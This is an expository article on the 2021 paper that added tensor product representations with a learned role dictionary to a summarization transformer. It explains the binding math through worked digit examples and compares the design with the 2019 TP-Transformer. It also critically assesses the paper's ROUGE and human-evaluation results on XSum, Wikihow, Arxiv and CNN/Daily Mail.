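# Tensor product representations in a summarization transformer: the 2021 paper by Jiang, Celikyilmaz, Smolensky and colleagues

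## Abstractive summarization and tensor product representations

Abstractive summarization is the task of writing a short version of a document in new sentences, rather than copying sentences from the source as extractive summarization does. By 2021 the best abstractive systems were transformers, the type of neural network that also underlies large language models. In June of that year Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, proposed a modified transformer that gives every word two vectors (lists of numbers) and multiplies them together. One vector is intended to represent the word's place in the structure of the sentence, and the other its content.

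The multiplication comes from tensor product representations, or TPRs, a method that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed in the late 1980s. Smolensky is the third of the paper's ten authors and was at both Microsoft Research and Johns Hopkins University. Yichen Jiang and Mohit Bansal were at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, and the rest were at either Microsoft Research or Johns Hopkins. Jiang and colleagues published the work at NAACL 2021, the conference of the North American Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

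### The plane on the beach

The paper's opening example is a news story from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced the collection for abstractive summarization. Each article begins with a one-sentence summary by a professional writer, usually the article's author.

In this story, a small plane came down on a beach south-west of Lisbon. One sentence gives the location. In another, the National Maritime Authority reports that a middle-aged man and a young girl died because they could not avoid the plane. A third says the victims had been sunbathing when the plane made its emergency landing, and a fourth describes video of a small recreational plane standing on the sand, apparently intact. In its summary, the BBC draws on all four sentences to report that a man and a child died after a light aircraft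 made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal.

Copying would not produce that sentence, because its facts are in different parts of the article. The writer also calls the young girl a child and the recreational plane a light aircraft, and uses "after" to express a relation taken from the article as a whole. It is also easy to join the right facts wrongly. A summary saying that a man and a child died when *their* light aircraft made an emergency landing would use nearly the same words but be false. Jiang and colleagues held that the transformers of 2021 still struggled to combine several facts into one grammatical sentence while keeping the relations between them intact.

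### What a transformer does

A transformer represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the vectors in the layer below.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. An attention head compares one token's vector with the vectors of the others, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and returns a weighted sum of information from those tokens. A layer runs several heads in parallel, combines their results, and passes the combination through a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The summarizers discussed here have two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the source document and a decoder that produces the summary one token at a time. The decoder attends both to the tokens it has produced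 so far and to the encoder's final vectors.

This design doesn't reserve separate parts of a token's vector for grammar and meaning. In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe the attention weights as a graph of links between tokens. In good models, those links partly match the relations that linguists posit between words. But the links exist only while the layer is using them. Later layers receive the information that travelled along a link, but no explicit record of what the link was.

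### Roles, fillers and binding

The difficulty is older than the transformer. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates it with a network that represents a scene by switching on the features it contains. If those features are red, green, apple and pear, the same pattern stands for a red apple with a green pear and for a green apple with a red pear, because it doesn't record which color belongs to which fruit. The false summary of the plane accident has much the same fault.

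Smolensky proposed a general remedy in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and presented it at greater length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The method starts by describing a structure as a set of roles with fillers. A role is a position or function in the structure, and a filler is whatever occupies it. The string *aba*, for instance, has the roles first, second and third, with the fillers *a*, *b* and *a*. Because the roles record the order, the role-filler pairs can be listed in any sequence without losing information.

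The pairs then have to become numbers. Each role gets a vector and each filler gets a vector. Binding a filler to a role means taking their tensor product, which consists of every product of a number from one vector with a number from the other; for two vectors this is a matrix. The tensor product representation of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

TPR = r₁ ⊗ f₁ + r₂ ⊗ f₂ + …

where r is a role vector, f is the vector of its filler and ⊗ is the tensor product.

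Jiang and colleagues use the number 985 as their illustration. Two digits are enough to show the arithmetic, so take 85. Let the ones place have the role vector (0.6, 0.8) and the tens place (0.8, −0.6). Let the digit 5 be (1, 2) and the digit 8 be (3, 1). With the role as a column and the filler as a row, the steps are these:

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Ones role bound to 5 | (0.6, 1.2) | (0.8, 1.6) |
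| Tens role bound to 8 | (2.4, 0.8) | (−1.8, −0.6) |
| Sum, representing 85 | (3, 2) | (−1, 1) |

Multiplying the summed matrix by a role's vector recovers the digit in that role. For the ones place this gives 0.6 × (3, 2) + 0.8 × (−1, 1) = (1, 2), which is the 5. For the tens place it gives 0.8 × (3, 2) − 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (3, 1), which is the 8. The number 58 has the same digits in exchanged roles, and its matrix has the rows (2.6, 2.2) and (1.8, −0.4). Adding the digit vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both 85 and 58.

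Recovery is this easy because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length one. Smolensky proved that every filler can still be recovered exactly under a weaker condition, that each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. For example, if the roles are (1, 0) for ones and (0.6, 0.8) for tens, they are independent but not at right angles. Multiplying by the ones role now returns (2.8, 2.6), which is the vector for 5 plus 0.6 times the vector for 8. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead returns (1, 2), the vector for 5 alone, because the inner product of (1, −0.75) with the ones role is 1 and with the tens role is 0. Independent roles always have such "unbinding" vectors.

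Without independent role vectors, there is no such guarantee. In the extreme case, where ones and tens share one vector, 85 and 58 produce the same matrix, and the original number can't be recovered from it. For *n* role vectors to be independent, each must contain at least *n* numbers. The size of the matrix is the length of the role vector times the length of the filler vector, so it grows as more independent roles are added. To limit this growth, the transformers below use a form of multiplication that needs less memory and computation.

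A TPR represents a filler with the same vector in every role. Smolensky and colleagues give the example of *lock*, which is the second part of *unlock* and the first part of *lockable*. Because the representations of both words contain the same vector for *lock*, whatever a network has learned about it in one position is available in the other.

### From designed roles to learned ones

Smolensky began his work on tensor product representations as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued in 1988 that neural networks were inadequate because they could not properly represent symbolic structure. Some neural-network researchers also objected to his approach, because they thought a network with the right learning rule would find its own way of representing sentences, so theorists need not design one. Smolensky replied that the learning methods of the day could not yet do this,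 and that even if they improved enough, somebody would still have to explain what the network had done. Jiang, Celikyilmaz, Smolensky and colleagues took up the same dispute in 2021 with much better learning methods.

Designing roles by hand is simple for digits but harder for sentences, where the roles would have to cover tense, the relation of a verb to its subject and object, and much else. Jiang and colleagues call designing roles for sentences by hand infeasible. From 2017 on, several groups therefore used training to determine the roles.

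The most important precursor to the summarizer was *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations*, by Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017). They built a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For each word, the version they analysed assigns weights to 100 learned symbols and 20 learned roles, then binds the resulting symbol vector to the resulting role vector. An extra term in the training objective favours weights that select one symbol and one role. The symbols and roles have no meaning before training, and the training data have no grammatical labels.

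Some of the learned roles nevertheless looked grammatical. Of the words that strongly activated role 9, 96% were determiners such as *the* or *an*. Role 6 got high weight for all 77 occurrences of *they* and for none of the 34 occurrences of *them*, which suggests a distinction between subject and object. Other roles matched grammar less closely. One that the researchers interpreted as "predicate" consisted mostly of verbs and adjectives, but the network assigned only 4% of verbs to it. A larger version of the network, with 600 symbols and 100 roles, found the exact answer for 66.6% of test questions, against 67.1% for the standard system it modified, so adding readable roles made little difference to accuracy.

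Other recurrent models applied TPRs to image captioning, including those in *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) and *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2018). Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) added TPRs to the transformer in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*. Their TP-Transformer, which they trained on mathematics problems, binds a role vector to each attention head's output. It computes its roles freely instead of choosing them from a table. The 2021 summarizer is also a TP-Transformer, but it selects its roles from a learned table, the role dictionary, as the question-answering network did.

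*Neurocompositional computing* describes a small experiment that suggests how much such structure can help. Networks had to copy sequences of five digits. The training data left out every sequence in which a digit stood in the position of its own number, such as a 4 in fourth place, so a network could copy those sequences only by treating digit and position separately. Out of 100 networks of each type, none of the older recurrent networks learned to copy every possible sequence, while about a third of the plain transformers and more than two thirds of the TP-Transformers did. On this toy task, built-in roles made success much more likely but were not necessary for it.

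In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether ordinary networks form TPRs without being designed to. They trained recurrent networks to reproduce short digit strings, fitted a TPR to the internal vectors, and then replaced the network's own encoder with the fitted TPR. For one type of network, the original decoder still reproduced more than 99% of the strings, so that network had in effect learned a TPR. Another type matched none of the role schemes they tried. The evidence was also weaker for four networks that processed real sentences. On most tests, a "bag of words", in which all words share one role and order is lost, approximated their vectors almost as well as the structured schemes did.

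### The argument in four premises

Jiang and colleagues do not number the steps of their case for the summarizer, but it rests on four premises.

1. **Abstractive summaries need facts composed through syntax.** The pieces of a good summary are scattered over the source, and grammatical, temporal and causal relations connect them. If this is right, a model with a better hold on structure should help most where summaries copy least.

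2. **An ordinary transformer does not develop TPRs by itself on natural language.** The authors accept the digit-string result. They argue that networks get there unaided only when the structure of the task is "simple and blatant" and the training data display it thoroughly, which is not the case for news articles. They also cite work that found traces of syntax in BERT, a plain transformer that Google trained on large amounts of text. So the premise has to be about this particular form of code; it cannot be that ordinary transformers lack syntactic information.

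3. **A role dictionary makes roles discrete and syntactic.** A model that picks from a short table will produce roles of a few distinct kinds. The authors believe that syntax suits such a space, while meaning needs a richer one, and so expect syntax to settle in the roles and meaning in the fillers. No label in the training data tells the model to divide them that way. A year later Smolensky and colleagues described this division as something the summarizer had in fact invented.

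4. **This separation is why the summaries improve.** With structure and content apart, the decoder should have better control over both. This is a claim about causes, and the other three premises do not settle it. The roles could turn out to be discrete and syntactic, and the summaries better, while the improvement came from something else that changed along with them, such as the additional parameters that role vectors bring.

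## How the model computes roles and binds them to fillers

Schlag and colleagues gave each attention head a role vector and multiplied the head's output by it to record the links that attention makes between tokens. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues kept the multiplication but changed where the role comes from, what it multiplies and what the layer does with the product. These changes affect how far the layer separates structure from content, a separation that the fourth premise assumes.

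### The 2019 TP-Transformer

An ordinary attention head multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares queries with keys to set the attention weights, then outputs the weighted sum of the values. In the TP-Transformer, this output is the filler, and each head applies one more learned matrix to the same token vector to get the role. The head binds the filler to the role with the Hadamard product (written ⊙), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The model has eight heads and token vectors of 512 numbers, so each head's filler and role have 64 numbers. Another matrix per head expands the product to 512 numbers, and the layer sums the eight results.

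Schlag and colleagues wanted to remove an ambiguity they saw in stacked attention layers. Suppose that in the expression (a/b)/(c/d), *a* attends to *b* and *c* attends to *d*. Leaving out the matrices, the vector at *a* becomes a + b and the vector at *c* becomes c + d. A position in the next layer that attends equally to both receives half of a + b + c + d. It would receive the same vector from (a/d)/(c/b), where *a* attends to *d* and *c* to *b*. With roles, it receives half of a + b ⊙ r_a + c + d ⊙ r_c from the first expression and half of a + d ⊙ r_a + c + b ⊙ r_c from the second. If the roles at *a* and *c* differ, these vectors will generally differ too.

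The derivation uses a simplified network with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers. Schlag and colleagues accepted that a full transformer could resolve the ambiguity with other heads or with nonlinear steps between attention layers, but doubted that it would do so cleanly. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (Russin, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) later tested the trained models on short problems with single-digit numbers. On problems of the form (x₁ + x₂)/x₃ + (x₄ + x₅)/x₆, where exchanging the two denominators usually changes the answer, the plain transformer solved 98% and the TP-Transformer 96%, so the ambiguity did little harm there. On x₁ + x₂ × x₃, the plain transformer solved 38% and the TP-Transformer 92%, but the plain transformer had trained for less than half as many steps.

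The main test was the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 types of computer-generated problem, including algebra, calculus and probability. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right. Interpolation problems resemble the training problems, while extrapolation problems go beyond them, for example with larger numbers or more terms. After a million training steps, the models scored as follows:

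| Model | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The full TP-Transformer set a new record, but it had 4.9 million more weights than the plain model. Model B, which is slightly smaller than the plain model, kept less than half of the interpolation gain and did worse on extrapolation. Model C is the smallest and has the best extrapolation score. With only one figure for each model, it is hard to know how much of a one-point difference is due to chance.

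The learned roles reflected the structure of the problems. Schlag and colleagues took the role vectors that one head produced on 128 arithmetic problems and grouped them into 20 clusters. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, the clusters for the second fraction switched. A number in the denominator of a denominator therefore had a numerator's role, which is correct because dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its inverse.

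### The 2021 layer, step by step

Jiang and colleagues used the same sizes, with six encoder layers, six decoder layers, eight heads and vectors of 512 numbers. For each token, an attention step in their model works like this:

1. The layer normalizes its input vectors, which puts them on a common scale, and runs the eight attention heads in the usual way. A learned matrix mixes the heads' outputs into one vector of 512 numbers. The layer adds the normalized input to this vector, and the sum is the filler, F.
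2. Eight "role heads" each multiply F by a learned matrix, W_r^h, to get 50 scores, one for every entry in the role dictionary. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
3. Each role head takes the weighted average of the 50 role embeddings, so that R^h = softmax(F W_r^h) r. Here r is the dictionary, whose embeddings have 64 numbers each and which the model scales to length one.
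4. The layer joins the eight averages end to end into one role vector R of 512 numbers.
5. It outputs R ⊙ F + F.

The feed-forward network then processes the result. A decoder layer runs the five steps twice before its feed-forward network, once for each kind of attention.

The role heads do not correspond to the attention heads. The matrix in step 1 has already mixed the attention heads' outputs, so the third role head, for instance, multiplies entries 129 to 192 of the mixture. Each of the eight role heads makes its own selection from the dictionary of 50 embeddings, so if each chose a single embedding, there would be 50⁸, or about 39 trillion, possible role vectors.

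Jiang and colleagues rely on the softmax and, unlike Palangi and colleagues, describe no training term that rewards selecting a single role. They tried dictionaries of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 embeddings and kept the size that did best on validation data.

The layer computes the role entirely from the filler F, so two tokens with the same filler at the same step always get the same role. In a classical TPR, any filler can occupy any role. For the model to give a noun one role as subject and another as object, the noun's two fillers must already differ in a way that reflects its grammatical function. F therefore can't be pure content if the roles are to encode grammar. The 2019 design avoids this dependence because it computes the role from the token's own input and the filler from the tokens it attends to.

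### Binding as rescaling

Adding the unbound filler in step 5 preserves information that multiplying by the role could erase. *Structural Biases for Improving Transformers on Translation into Morphologically Rich Languages* (Soulos, Rao and colleagues, 2022) explains a similar addition in its own TP-Transformer, which several of the same researchers helped build. If a role entry is close to zero, multiplying by it erases the corresponding entry of the filler. It also blocks learning, because the gradient, the signal used to correct the model during training, passes back through the same multiplication. Adding the filler back lets both the filler's information and the gradient bypass the role.

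The output R ⊙ F + F equals F ⊙ (1 + R), where 1 is a vector of ones, so binding multiplies each entry of the filler by one plus the corresponding entry of the role. The role embeddings have length one, and R^h is an average of them, so its length is at most one and the squares of its 64 entries add up to at most 1. The root mean square of the entries is therefore at most √(1/64), or 0.125, and a typical factor differs from one by an eighth or less. A factor can reach 0 or 2 only if one entry of R^h is −1 or 1, in which case the other 63 factors are exactly one. No factor can be negative, so binding never reverses the sign of a filler entry.

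A small example uses the filler (2, −1, 0.5, 3) and two possible roles of length one:

| Role R | Factors 1 + R | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5) | (3, −1.5, 0.25, 4.5) |
| (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | (1, −1.5, 0.75, 4.5) |

The outputs differ in the first and third entries, where the roles differ. The effect is four times as large as in the real model because each role here has only four numbers, while the real model spreads a role of length one over 64 numbers.

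Without the added filler, typical factors would be at most an eighth, so the layer would shrink the whole token vector at every attention step, including the input it had just added. The 2019 model avoids this because its roles multiply only the attention output, and the input bypasses them.

Rescaling a vector's entries by computed factors is common in neural networks. In *FiLM*, Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) studied a general version that multiplies each feature by one computed number and adds another. In their system, a question about an image determined how to scale and shift the features of the network that processed the image. They contrasted this with gates that scale a vector by factors computed from the same vector. The 2021 layer is closer to those gates, since R depends on F alone.

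Schlag and colleagues also noticed the resemblance to gates and compared their TP-Transformer with the Gated Transformer-XL, which gates the output of a whole attention layer. They said the main difference was that the TP-Transformer binds each head's output before summing. Jiang and colleagues bind after combining the heads, so their model lacks this difference, and only the dictionary distinguishes it from a gated transformer. A small rescaling can still matter, because the next layer's weights can amplify it.

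### Where the extra parameters come from

Computing roles takes additional weights, but Jiang and colleagues report only the total number of weights for each model. The last column below is reconstructed from the layer sizes, which account for the totals exactly.

| Model | Parameters | More than plain | Per attention step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 60,506,880 | | |
| Continuous roles | 65,234,688 | 4,727,808 | 262,656 |
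| Discrete roles | 64,258,080 | 3,751,200 | 208,400 |

There are 18 attention steps, one in each encoder layer and two in each decoder layer. In the discrete-role model, each step needs 8 × 512 × 50 weights to score the roles, 8 × 50 constants to add to the scores, and 50 × 64 numbers for the dictionary, which comes to 208,400. The published equation omits the constants, but the total fits only if they are included. The total also implies that the eight role heads share a dictionary and that each decoder layer has two dictionaries. The continuous-role model needs a 512 × 512 matrix and 512 constants at each step, or 262,656 numbers.

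The discrete-role model is thus 6.2% larger than the plain transformer, so any difference in their results could be partly due to size rather than roles. Size can't explain an advantage over the continuous-role model, which is even larger. Jiang and colleagues did not enlarge the plain transformer to match, as Soulos and colleagues did for their translation experiments. Soulos and colleagues widened the plain model's queries, keys and values from 64 numbers to 80, which gave it 74,375,936 parameters, compared with 74,385,152 for the TP-Transformer.

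### How much of the tensor product survives

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) still defines a TPR as Smolensky did, with the full tensor product. The Hadamard product keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product. Some other methods for representing symbols as vectors, such as Multiply Add Permute, also use the Hadamard product instead of the full tensor product, as *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (2024) explains.

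In the earlier example, the matrix for 85 has the diagonal (3, 1) and the matrix for 58 has (2.6, −0.4), so the diagonal is enough to distinguish the two numbers. Schlag and colleagues rely on this property when they argue that the Hadamard product still distinguishes a/b from b/a. But the guarantee is weaker than with the full tensor product, where exchanging two different fillers between two different roles always changes the sum. With the Hadamard product, the sum stays the same if the fillers differ only in entries where the roles agree.

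Recovering the fillers is harder still. (3, 1) is also the vector for the digit 8 alone, and two numbers can't determine the four in the original digits. More generally, Qiu (2023) proved in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing* that error-free unbinding needs about as many numbers as there are possible pairs, which is *d*² for *d* possible elements. Compressed forms such as the Hadamard product must therefore lose information. Fifty role embeddings of 64 numbers each could be linearly independent, but the guarantee of exact recovery that *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) restates applies to the full tensor product.

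Schlag and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to accept the loss. A full tensor product would give each head a matrix of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the layer has room for only 64. The best compression keeps the 64 directions in which these matrices vary most across the data. Suppose each direction is the tensor product of a filler direction m and a role direction n. The matrix for filler v and role r then has a component of (m · v)(n · r) in that direction. Computing all 64 components amounts to projecting v onto the filler directions and r onto the role directions, then taking the Hadamard product of the results. Learned matrices already produce v and r, so training can build these projections into them, and the model can learn the best compression without computing the 4,096 numbers.

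This shows what training could find if the supposition about product directions holds. Even the best compression may be poor. If fillers and roles varied independently and equally in all directions, 64 directions would capture only a sixty-fourth of the variation. Schlag and colleagues expected the full tensor product to do better once there was enough computing power to train with it.

Jiang and colleagues cite the 2019 result as their reason for using the Hadamard product, but it doesn't apply directly to their layer. Their filler F includes the layer's input, which is added without first being multiplied by a learned matrix. To re-express F in new directions, training would have to change the directions of the vectors passed between layers, which every layer uses, and different attention steps may need different directions. The output also includes the unbound F in its original coordinates.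 The eight role heads share one dictionary, so they can't each have their own role directions. The Hadamard product may still work well in this layer, but the 2019 argument doesn't show that it is optimal there.

Both models meet a looser standard. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) works with "linearly-transformed" TPRs, which allow a matrix and a constant vector to act on the TPR. Taking a diagonal is a linear operation, so the 2019 layer qualifies, with eight filler-role pairs per token. The 2021 output also qualifies, as the diagonal of F ⊗ (1 + R), but it has only one pair per token, and the standard is easy to meet. Given R, one can recover F by dividing by 1 + R, provided no entry of 1 + R is zero. Information loss begins when a later attention step adds several tokens' vectors together, which is also when binding has to keep the tokens' contents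 distinct.

### The two versions compared

| | 2019 TP-Transformer | 2021 discrete-role model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | Learned projection of the layer's input | Weighted average from a dictionary, with weights computed from F |
| Possible roles | Any vector of 64 numbers per head | Averages of 50 learned embeddings, with a length of at most one |
| Filler | Output of one attention head | Combined output of all heads plus the layer's input |
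| Place of binding | Inside each head, before the heads are combined | After the heads are combined and the input is added |
| Unbound filler added | No | Yes |

The translation model of Soulos and colleagues computes roles freely and binds them inside each head, like the 2019 model, but adds the filler back, like the 2021 model.

Jiang and colleagues describe their continuous-role model as the TP-Transformer of Schlag and colleagues, with freely generated roles and no dictionary, but they don't specify whether it adds the filler back or where it binds roles to fillers. The parameter count is the same in every case, because the Hadamard product and the addition need no weights and the role projection is the same size in either position. Finding out would require checking the code they released, TPT-Summ. If their continuous-role model follows the 2019 design throughout, it differs from the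 discrete-role model in every row of the table, so a difference in scores can't be credited to the dictionary alone.

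## What the summarization tests showed

Jiang and colleagues compared a plain transformer, the continuous-role model and their own discrete-role model. They trained each model from random weights, separately on each of four collections of English documents with summaries. The strongest summarizers of the time were first trained on large amounts of general text, but skipping this step makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the architecture.

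### The four datasets

| Dataset | Documents | Words per document | Words per summary | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (BBC news) | 226,711 | 431 | 23 | 1.2 |
| Wikihow (how-to guides) | 204,004 | 580 | 62 | |
| Arxiv (scientific papers) | 215,913 | 6,914 | 293 | 3.8 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 312,085 | 790 | 56 | 3.8 |

Density measures copying by averaging, over every word in a summary, the length of the copied stretch that the word belongs to. In *BIGPATENT*, Sharma, Li and Wang (2019) calculated it for three of the four datasets. At a density of 1.2, most copied words stand alone, while at 3.8 the average word is in a copied stretch of about four words. Another measure is the share of adjacent word pairs in the summary that never occur in the article. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* reports 83% for XSum and about 54% for both CNN and the Daily Mail.

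Wikihow has no density figure in the table, but its summaries also copy little. Each step in a Wikihow guide opens with a bold line that sums it up. Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *WikiHow*, joined the bold lines to make the summary and the remaining text to make the article. They reported that the summaries and articles shared no runs of four or more words. The Arxiv task is to write a paper's abstract from its body, and the CNN/Daily Mail task is to write the bullet points that accompany a news story.

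### ROUGE and METEOR

ROUGE measures how much a generated summary overlaps with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Jiang and colleagues report F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the reference that the summary matches with the share of the summary that matches the reference. METEOR, their second metric, can also credit synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem.

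ROUGE doesn't use the source document or measure whether a summary is true. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that a false summary can outscore a correct one that uses synonyms. For example, a summary of the plane accident on the Portuguese beach could repeat the BBC's 21 words but change "a light aircraft" to "their light aircraft", which makes it false. It would still outscore a true summary in different words, such as "Two people, one of them a child, died on a Portuguese beach when a small plane came down."

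| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, one word changed | 95.2 | 90.0 | 95.2 |
| True, reworded | 30.8 | 10.8 | 25.6 |

### The scores

The table gives ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores on the test sets. The models generated the summaries with beam search, keeping the four most probable partial summaries at each step.

| Dataset | Plain | Discrete roles | Continuous roles |
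|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 34.46 / 12.97 / 27.21 | 35.84 / 14.06 / 28.40 | 32.01 / 11.26 / 25.19 |
| Wikihow | 35.91 / 13.49 / 27.01 | 36.70 / 13.75 / 27.36 | 30.13 / 8.50 / 20.78 |
| Arxiv | 38.01 / 11.33 / 34.02 | 38.36 / 11.43 / 34.29 | 34.68 / 8.50 / 31.15 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 41.22 / 18.70 / 38.09 | 41.01 / 18.38 / 37.91 | 40.68 / 18.19 / 37.70 |

The discrete-role model leads on three datasets and the plain transformer leads on CNN/Daily Mail. The continuous-role model comes last on all four. The order is the same on METEOR, where the discrete-role model scores higher than the plain transformer by 1.37 on XSum, 0.96 on Wikihow and 0.42 on Arxiv, and lower by 0.16 on CNN/Daily Mail.

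Jiang and colleagues describe the XSum advantage as statistically significant. On Wikihow and Arxiv, they mark the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L gains as significant but not the ROUGE-2 gains, although ROUGE-2 depends more than ROUGE-1 on how words are combined. They say the models perform similarly on CNN/Daily Mail, but they mark the plain transformer's ROUGE-2 lead there as significant. They give only one score per model and setting, so it isn't clear how much the results would change if they retrained the models from different random weights.

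Readers may not notice a significant difference in ROUGE scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, compared ROUGE's ranking of summarizers with the ranking by human judges. Among pairs of systems less than 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart, the correlation was 0.08 on one set of human judgments and zero on another. ROUGE did rank systems in the right order when they were 5 to 10 points apart. These estimates are rough because all the data came from CNN/Daily Mail and few pairs were within 0.5 points of each other. Still, they suggest that the gain of 0.35 on Arxiv and the loss of 0.21 on CNN/Daily Mail are almost no guide to which summaries people would prefer. The gains of 1.38 on XSum and 0.79 on Wikihow are larger, but well short of 5 points.

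Pretrained models were already far ahead on XSum. *BART* (2019) reports a ROUGE-1 of 45.14 and *PEGASUS* (2019) reports 47.21, about 9 and 11 points above the discrete-role model. PEGASUS has 568 million parameters, almost nine times as many as the discrete-role model. Summarization has since moved on to general-purpose language models, and trust in ROUGE has fallen. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people strongly prefer summaries from prompted models such as GPT-3 to those from earlier fine-tuned systems, although the prompted models score much lower on ROUGE. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, used human ratings, model judges and fact checking. Their human raters ranked human-written summaries above those of five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The human summaries were more informative and faithful,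 but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since replaced by newer models, scored higher on coherence.

### Does the gain grow with abstractiveness?

Jiang and colleagues note that the gain is largest on XSum, where a summary often combines several scattered facts in one sentence, and disappears on CNN/Daily Mail, the least abstractive dataset. The ROUGE-1 differences decrease in the order their first premise predicts, from XSum through Wikihow and Arxiv to CNN/Daily Mail.

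The order is less reliable than it looks. Arxiv and CNN/Daily Mail have the same density, yet the new model gains on one and loses on the other. The order also changes without beam search, when the ROUGE-1 gain is 0.82 on Arxiv and 0.79 on Wikihow, and the ROUGE-L gain is twice as large on Arxiv as on Wikihow.

CNN/Daily Mail also leaves less room for any model to improve. Copying the first three sentences of the article gets a ROUGE-1 of 40.42, according to *BART*, and all three of the models here score within a point of that. On XSum, copying the first sentence gets only 16.30. Many kinds of model improvement may produce larger gains on XSum, since pretraining, which involves no role vectors, also helps most there. *PEGASUS* compares a pretrained transformer with one of the same size without pretraining, after training both on the summaries. Pretraining adds 9.0 points on XSum, 4.1 on Wikihow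 and 3.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, and lowers the score by 0.8 on Arxiv.

A more direct test would sort one dataset's test articles by how much their reference summaries copy from them, and check whether the gain rises as copying falls. This would keep subject, length and amount of training data roughly constant. Jiang and colleagues compare only whole datasets, and four are too few to separate the effect of abstractiveness from the effects of other differences between them.

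### What the human judges preferred

Jiang and colleagues also drew 120 random test examples from each of two datasets, XSum and Wikihow. Three people saw the source document, the reference and the two models' summaries in shuffled order. They chose the better summary on six questions, and the majority vote decided the result for each example. In the table below, saliency means covering the important content.

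| Question | Discrete roles | Plain | Tie or no agreement | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: grammar | 47 | 39 | 34 | 0.45 |
| XSum: faithfulness | 46 | 43 | 31 | 0.83 |
| XSum: saliency | 47 | 50 | 23 | 0.84 |
| XSum: overall | 52 | 48 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Wikihow: grammar | 48 | 45 | 27 | 0.84 |
| Wikihow: faithfulness | 46 | 43 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Wikihow: saliency | 47 | 54 | 19 | 0.55 |
| Wikihow: overall | 59 | 43 | 18 | 0.14 |

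On coherency the models tied on both datasets. On repetition the new model led by 42 to 38 on XSum and tied on Wikihow.

Jiang and colleagues call the new model "significantly better" in grammar on XSum and in overall preference on Wikihow. They name no statistical test for the votes, and their table only underlines leads of at least five. The last column above shows the results of a two-sided sign test, which excludes ties and measures how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven. That would happen 45% of the time for XSum grammar and 14% of the time for Wikihow overall preference. With 102 untied examples, meeting the usual 5% threshold would take a split of about 62 to 40. The plain model's seven-vote lead on Wikihow saliency is also underlined, but Jiang and colleagues say only that it received more votes.

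The votes do not confirm the ROUGE gains, although 120 examples are too few to rule out a modest improvement. They give even less support to the claim in the paper's introduction that the structured representations improve factuality. The new model's lead of 46 to 43 on faithfulness is nearly even, and the model trails on saliency on both datasets.

### Facts that are not in the article

XSum has a flaw that could distort the comparison. Its reference summaries are the opening sentences of BBC stories, and the rest of a story may not repeat the information in its opening. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three annotators check 500 of these references against the remaining text. In 76.9% of them, all three marked at least one word as unsupported.

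A model can therefore raise its ROUGE score by guessing facts that the article doesn't contain. Conversely, *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes a method that made XSum summaries more faithful but lowered their ROUGE-L, and attributes the drop to the unfaithful reference summaries.

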